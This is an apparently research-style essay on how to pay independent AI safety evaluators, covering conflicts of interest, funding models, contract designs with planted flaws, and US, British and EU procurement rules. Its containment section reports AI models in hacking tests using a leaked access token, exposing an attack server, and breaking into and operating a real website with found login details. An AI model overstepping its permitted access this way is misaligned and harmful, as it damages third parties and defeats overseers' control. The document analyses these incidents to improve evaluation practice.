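A second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), criticises the Forum's 19-page standard for independent evaluations. The standard includes a question about whether evaluation staff currently work for the AI company or its direct competitors, but none specifically about recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. The journal PNAS, by comparison, counts competing interests from the previous four years. In an assessment of Anthropic that METR published in November 2026, one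 evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist correctly recorded that nobody worked for both organisations. METR disclosed the talks, which is how Bak-Coleman knew of them, but a reader who relied on the checklist would have missed them.

The standard also lets a competitor have a stake in the evaluator if the evaluator discloses it. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an AI research company, in 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman notes that it isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If it did, the usual worry about lenient evaluators would be reversed, because Anthropic might gain from a harsh report on OpenAI.

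None of these examples shows that an evaluator softened or exaggerated a finding. Their effect on testing effort is also hard to predict, since somebody hoping for a job at an AI company might go easy on it or try to impress it with a clever attack. A job offer that includes shares is more worrying. The forum post *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* makes this point about AI companies' own staff, who could lose a great deal of money if they raised an alarm that stopped a release. The post quotes the objection that a warning carries more weight when the person giving it stands to lose by it, but this is little help if the prospect of the loss keeps people quiet.

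Personal ties have drawn criticism too. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the top AI companies. A lead investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people from leading AI companies are well suited to judging what models can do.

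Critics also dislike evaluators' links to effective altruism, many of whose supporters worry about disasters caused by AI. Money and friendships in the industry might make an evaluator too lenient, but a strong belief that AI is dangerous would more likely have the opposite effect, making it search hard and exaggerate the danger of what it finds. A buyer worried about shallow testing might even prefer an evaluator with that bias, as long as somebody else confirmed the flaws it reported.

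In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees, as METR has disclosed. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw. Gyges also says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The last objection is the hardest to answer because better disclosure wouldn't fix it, and only a law or a binding contract could stop a company from removing an evaluator it disliked.

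METR says that it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluation of the most advanced models. A stricter rule, such as a ban on anyone who had recently worked for an AI company or who lived with someone who did, would exclude some of the people best able to find a subtle flaw. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and audit work.

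### Who else could pay?

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the company under test: a levy on the industry, a pool run by a regulator, insurers, and business customers in high-stakes or regulated sectors. A mixture is also possible.

A levy could raise enough money quite easily. A company with $500 million in annual sales would pay $500,000 at a rate of 0.1% of revenue, enough for two evaluations like the one in the 20-week example. A company with $20 billion in sales would pay enough for 83. But a levy determines only where the money comes from. If each company could still choose its evaluator, or if an industry body chose, lenient evaluators would keep their advantage.

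A regulator-run pool is closest to the system that worked in Gujarat, especially if the regulator also assigned the evaluators. The regulator would need enough expertise to know which evaluators can do which tests, and the legal power to make AI companies admit them. The Gujarat trial lasted only two years and used money raised for the study, so it can't show whether a government would keep fees high enough when budgets were tight. Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing back-checks might start to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

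Brundage and colleagues think insurers deserve particular attention because they lose money when an evaluator misses a flaw that leads to a claim. But an insurer's losses are capped at the policy limit. In the 20-week example, an insurer that could lose at most $10 million would want about 30 weeks of testing. If the flaw could do $1 billion of damage, someone who bore all of it would want about 76 weeks. Insurers can also exclude a risk from their policies, and one that didn't cover catastrophes would have no financial reason to test for them. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' requests about AI exclusions quickly.

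A hospital or bank that relies on an AI model would want to know whether it makes dangerous mistakes or leaks data. It would have much less reason to pay to test whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon. Each customer would also prefer that another one pay, since they all benefit when one of them finds a flaw. Customers may therefore be good buyers of tests for their own industry but not for public dangers.

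Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of these models yet. They think payment by the inspected company carries a serious risk of bias, conscious or not, and want others to explore the alternatives urgently. But they found little evidence on how well the alternatives work and consider it unclear which would suit the AI industry. Their restraint is to their credit, because several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators, which would benefit from any scheme that brought in more money. In the meantime, they want evaluators to disclose their financial relationships, and standard contract terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor.

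A test has to cover the right things, whoever pays for it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

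## Which contract suits which kind of evaluation?

A buyer should choose payment terms according to how much of the work it can describe beforehand and check afterwards. One evaluation may contain several kinds of work, so it may need more than one kind of payment.

### Benchmark runs and reviews

A fixed price suits a benchmark run that the buyer can specify in full. The contract can name the model version, the questions, the number of attempts per question and the token limit, and the buyer can check the logs to see whether the evaluator kept to them. Nine countries and the European Union have published guidance that a buyer could turn into contract terms. This guidance, *Best Practice* from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to keep the model's inputs and outputs, the automatic grader's logs, the exact version of the test code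 and the settings for each run.

The main objection to a fixed price is that it rewards the evaluator for accepting the first settings that work, rather than finding good ones before the final run. The guidance suggests adjusting prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the questions and reporting results only from questions set aside for the final run. It doesn't settle whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice, so the buyer has to decide how much adjusting to pay for. The buyer could pay a weekly rate for four weeks of this work, then agree a price for the final run.

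A fixed price also suits a replication. The Frontier Model Forum says assessors usually rerun only the results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, which keeps the job small. But they need a nearly identical model and the original prompts and scoring rules, which companies often find hard to supply. The contract should make the company pay for delays caused by missing documents, or the evaluator may fill the gaps with guesses. For a methodology review, the buyer can pay a fixed sum for an agreed number of expert days and judge the written criticism for itself.

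### Open-ended red-teaming

For open-ended red-teaming, the buyer should reimburse the evaluator's effort up to a ceiling, because nobody can list the best attacks in advance. Paying for a short planning stage first can help the buyer set a more sensible ceiling. PublicTechnology describes a contract like this, worth almost £460,000, that AISI gave in 2024 to Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. The company had a month to plan the work with AISI's researchers. For the next five months, it had to supply a steady stream of attacks, defences and test results, and meet an AISI researcher weekly. AISI could extend the work by three months.

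Reimbursement pays for hours whether or not they produce new ideas, so an evaluator could run old attacks until it reached the ceiling. Weekly meetings help if the buyer sends somebody who can recognise an old attack. The buyer should also move attacks that have become routine onto a fixed-price list. The *FAR Overhaul* similarly advises US agencies to avoid long use of cost-reimbursement and hourly contracts once experience allows firmer prices.

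### Safeguard tests

The buyer of a safeguard test can confirm a successful attack by repeating it, so it can offer bounties as well as paying a team. According to the Frontier Model Forum, tests of a model with a limited release concentrate on skilled attackers who will invest a lot of effort, while tests of a widely available model must also consider what unskilled users could achieve through persistence. A paid team is better at imitating skilled attackers, while a public bounty suits tests of unskilled users because it attracts many persistent amateurs.

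A bounty could draw the paid team towards easy attacks, and the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions may forbid an embedded evaluator from accepting one. The buyer can avoid both problems by paying the team for its time and offering bounties only to other people.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests telling testers about known weaknesses so they don't waste time rediscovering them. A buyer could leave a few off the list and use them as planted flaws.

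### Incident investigations

An incident investigation suits hourly rates because its size becomes clear only as the evidence comes in. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack planned two days on site and spent six. At the 20-week example's rate of $12,000 per person per week, three people would cost $14,400 for two days and $43,200 for six, excluding computing costs.

The company and the investigator should agree on rates, access to data and publication rights before anything goes wrong. Otherwise they have to bargain during a crisis, while evidence may be disappearing. US agencies can use a "basic ordering agreement", which sets terms and pricing methods for future orders without committing the agency to place any.

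Hourly pay gives the investigator a reason to work slowly, so the agreement should set a ceiling for each stage. Under a standing agreement, the investigator may also not want to spoil the relationship with the company. The company could decide not to call the investigator, so the agreement should list the kinds of incident that oblige it to start an investigation.

### A combined contract for the 20-week example

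Reimbursing an evaluator's costs removes the reward for stopping early, and tying the fee to finding planted flaws rewards searching well. A buyer could do both by repaying costs up to $200,000 and holding back the $40,000 fee until the evaluator has found at least seven of ten planted flaws.

An evaluator that works all 20 weeks passes this test 96% of the time, so its fee averages about $39,000. If it stops after 8 weeks, it passes 27% of the time and its fee averages about $11,000.

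| Contract | Average profit at 8 weeks | Average profit at 20 weeks | Effect of stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of $240,000 | $160,000 | $40,000 | Gains $120,000 |
| Fixed price of $200,000, plus $40,000 for passing | $131,000 | $39,000 | Gains $92,000 |
| Costs repaid, plus a fixed fee of $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | No change |
| Costs repaid, plus $40,000 for passing | $11,000 | $39,000 | Loses $28,000 |

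Adding a $40,000 planted-flaw fee to a fixed-price contract does little, because the evaluator still keeps the $120,000 it saves. The fee works much better when the buyer reimburses the evaluator's costs.

A careful team that failed the test through bad luck would still recover its $200,000 and lose only its profit.

The buyer's average bill for the full 20 weeks would be about $239,000, plus the cost of making the planted flaws and checking the accounts.

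### What can still go wrong

In the earlier staffing example, stopping the evaluator from sending junior staff took a bonus of about $80,000. The $40,000 fee is half that, so the buyer would have to double it or name the senior staff in the contract.

A busy evaluator also has a small reason to leave early. If its team could earn a profit of $2,000 a week elsewhere and it cared only about money, it would earn the most by stopping after about 15 weeks, when each further week would add less than $2,000 to its average fee. Stopping then would gain it only about $5,000, and a clause requiring 20 person-weeks should be enough to keep it working.

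Padded hours are a bigger problem. An evaluator might bill for 20 weeks while its staff spent six of them on another client's project. It would collect $60,000 for work it hadn't done, but its chance of passing would fall only from 96% to 78%, lowering its average fee by about $7,000. An auditor might catch this fraud by comparing timesheets with computing logs.

If the evaluator can recognise the planted flaws, it can earn its fee with hardly any searching. The contract then works like ordinary cost-plus, where the evaluator gains nothing by being careful but still can't keep the money it saves by stopping.

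A low ceiling on repaid costs can bring back the incentive to stop. If the buyer repaid only $120,000, the evaluator would reach the ceiling after 12 weeks with a 65% chance of passing. Another week would cost it $10,000 and add about $3,000 to its average fee, so it would stop. A careful evaluator would lose about a third of its fee on average because the buyer had budgeted for too little work. With 12 weeks of funding, the buyer would have to lower the pass mark to five flaws to give careful work a 95% chance of passing, and it would still get a weaker test of the real model.

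### Terms to put in writing

Several of these gaps need specific clauses, whichever form of payment the buyer chooses.

| Term | What the contract should require | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Named staff | The named experts do a stated share of the work, and the buyer approves any replacement | The evaluator wins the job with experts and sends juniors |
| Elicitation budget | The evaluator spends a separate sum on better prompts, tools and longer runs | It accepts the first settings that work |
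| Log retention | The host of the model keeps complete logs, including failed runs, for a set period | The evaluator claims tests it never ran |
| Right to extend | The evaluator can spend up to four more weeks, at the buyer's expense, on an unexpected result | It buries a strange result in a footnote |
| Disclosure of gaps | The report lists what the evaluator didn't test and why, including any access the company refused | Readers mistake an untested area for a safe one |
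| Payment whatever the result | The buyer pays the agreed costs on delivery, and its opinion of the findings can't affect the fee | The evaluator softens its report to get paid |

The evaluator needs to record how it spent the elicitation budget. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends recording each setting the evaluator tried, the reason for each change and its effect, and labelling logs to distinguish trial runs from final ones. The buyer can then check whether the evaluator tried several approaches or ran the same one many times.

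British contracts show that buyers often need to change the amount of work. Contracts Finder (2024) records a cyber evaluation and advice contract for AISI that began on February 1, 2024. An April 8 update to the notice gave a new end date of April 25 and a new value of £293,151. The British government's 2024 contract for red-teaming with human experts also grew after the award.

The right to extend is most useful if the evaluator can start the extra work before the buyer approves it. Otherwise, a buyer close to a release date may delay its decision until the extra work no longer matters. To prevent abuse, the contract could require the evaluator to send the buyer a short explanation and the relevant transcript within a day. The buyer could then stop the extra work, but the report would have to say so.

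Independent funding would make the promise to pay whatever the result more credible, because a disappointed company can still hire somebody else next time.

### Paying for containment

An evaluator that tests a model's hacking ability also has to keep it from attacking real systems. OpenAI (2026) described failures at two outside testers in August.

AISI began a test on July 25 that required AI agents to break into a simulated network. AISI gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, as a real attacker would, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It told them which networks they could attack but not how they could use the internet.

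AISI found 19 events that went beyond the test, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model used an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. In the other, it exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, though there is no evidence that any outside system contacted it. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the activity within about an hour.

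Irregular's test was supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration mistake connected it. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address, so an OpenAI model broke into a real website. Irregular also found that the model had operated the site using login details it had discovered.

OpenAI doesn't suggest that a shortage of money caused either failure, and AISI is a government body that doesn't operate for profit. But a commercial evaluator could easily save money on containment. If containment took two of the 20 weeks, an evaluator paid a fixed price could save $20,000 by skipping it, and the report would look no worse.

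The combined contract makes this problem slightly worse. If the evaluator moved the two weeks from containment to searching, its chance of finding seven planted flaws would rise from 93% to 96%, adding about $1,300 to its average fee. The buyer should therefore pay for containment from a separate budget that the evaluator can't spend on testing.

Isolation is easier to check than a search for flaws. Before the test starts, an engineer can try to reach the internet from inside the test environment. This would probably have exposed the mistake at Irregular. It wouldn't have helped AISI, which had allowed internet access on purpose and needed clearer instructions for the agents and close monitoring.

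The contract should also pay for idle time after an evaluator reports an incident. Irregular paused its evaluations after discovering the problem. Under a fixed-price contract, each week of a pause could cost an evaluator $10,000 in staff time, which would give it a reason to keep testing and not report the incident.

OpenAI promised to review how it approves internet access and weaker safeguards in outside tests. It also promised to review what it expects on isolation, login details, monitoring and when to stop a test. Stricter rules will need more staff time, so a buyer that adds them without raising the budget will get less testing.

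### What companies and US agencies can sign

AI companies can generally adopt any of these payment terms. A government has to follow its own purchasing rules, and it usually needs the AI company's cooperation to get logs or plant flaws.

US agencies can reimburse costs only if they can't define the work well enough for a fixed price, or can't estimate its cost accurately enough. The supplier must have an accounting system that separates the costs of each contract, and the agency must have enough staff to supervise the work.

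An hourly contract requires a written finding that no other contract type is suitable, and a price ceiling that the supplier exceeds at its own risk. It must also set a separate rate for each category of labour, which makes it harder to bill junior staff at expert rates.

The rules are stricter for commercial services, roughly those that suppliers also sell on the open market. The *FAR Overhaul* bans cost reimbursement for these services and allows hourly contracts only if suppliers compete for the work and commonly sell such services to the public by the hour. The services of an evaluator that sells similar tests to several AI companies might well count as commercial. Agencies may also choose to treat purchases that help defend against cyber, nuclear, biological or chemical attacks as commercial. An agency that did so for a test of biological risks could not reimburse the evaluator's costs.

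The agency can more easily justify reimbursing the contractor's costs if it classifies the evaluation as research. But AIA, a trade association for aerospace companies, objects that the rewritten rules no longer describe cost reimbursement as usually appropriate for research. It fears that officials may impose fixed prices on work that nobody can specify precisely.

The ban on fees set as a percentage of cost applies to all agencies, and agencies must also forbid such fees in subcontracts under any contract that isn't firm-fixed-price. The statute published by GovInfo separately caps the fee in a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract at 10% of the estimated cost, or 15% for research and development. For a $200,000 evaluation, the cap is $20,000 or $30,000, so the $40,000 fixed fee in the example would be illegal.

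The limit might not apply to a fee that depends on planted flaws, because such a fee isn't fixed. If an agency applied the limit anyway and classed the work as research, stopping at 8 weeks would cost the evaluator about $21,000 instead of $28,000.

According to the White House, agencies committed about $120 billion to cost-reimbursement consulting contracts in the 2024 fiscal year. Under the April 2026 executive order, large contracts without a fixed price now also need the agency head's approval, unless they are for research and development or another exempt purpose. The threshold is $10 million at most agencies, $25 million at the Department of Homeland Security, $35 million at NASA and $100 million at the Pentagon. A single contract for 42 evaluations at $240,000 each would exceed $10 million.

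According to Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402*, this requirement applies to new solicitations from July 15, 2026, and to existing contracts with at least 18 months left. They say it also covers fixed-price, level-of-effort contracts, which pay a set sum for a stated amount of work. This is unfortunate for AI evaluation, because a level-of-effort contract, unlike an ordinary fixed-price one, forbids the evaluator to stop early.

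In its alert *FAR Council Updates Class Deviation Text for Part 16*, the law firm Wiley predicts delays for cost-reimbursement and hourly contracts. It also expects agencies to make more use of fixed-price contracts with performance-based fees, which don't need the agency head's approval. In the 20-week example, a fixed price of $200,000 with a $40,000 fee for finding planted flaws would still let the evaluator gain $92,000 by stopping early. An agency that wants thorough testing would do better to use a level-of-effort contract and ask for approval if required.

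### Britain and the European Union

Britain and the EU have no close equivalent of the US list of contract types or the general US ban on percentage fees. Their closest general rules are Britain's Procurement Act 2023 and the EU's Financial Regulation, which covers purchases by the European AI Office. Both deal mainly with how public bodies choose suppliers and when they can change a contract without a new competition. Public buyers there therefore have more freedom over payment terms than US agencies, but less legal guidance on which to choose.

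The British Act allows some changes if the original contract and the published notice clearly provide for them. A British agency that expects an evaluation to raise new questions should therefore include the right to extend in both documents.
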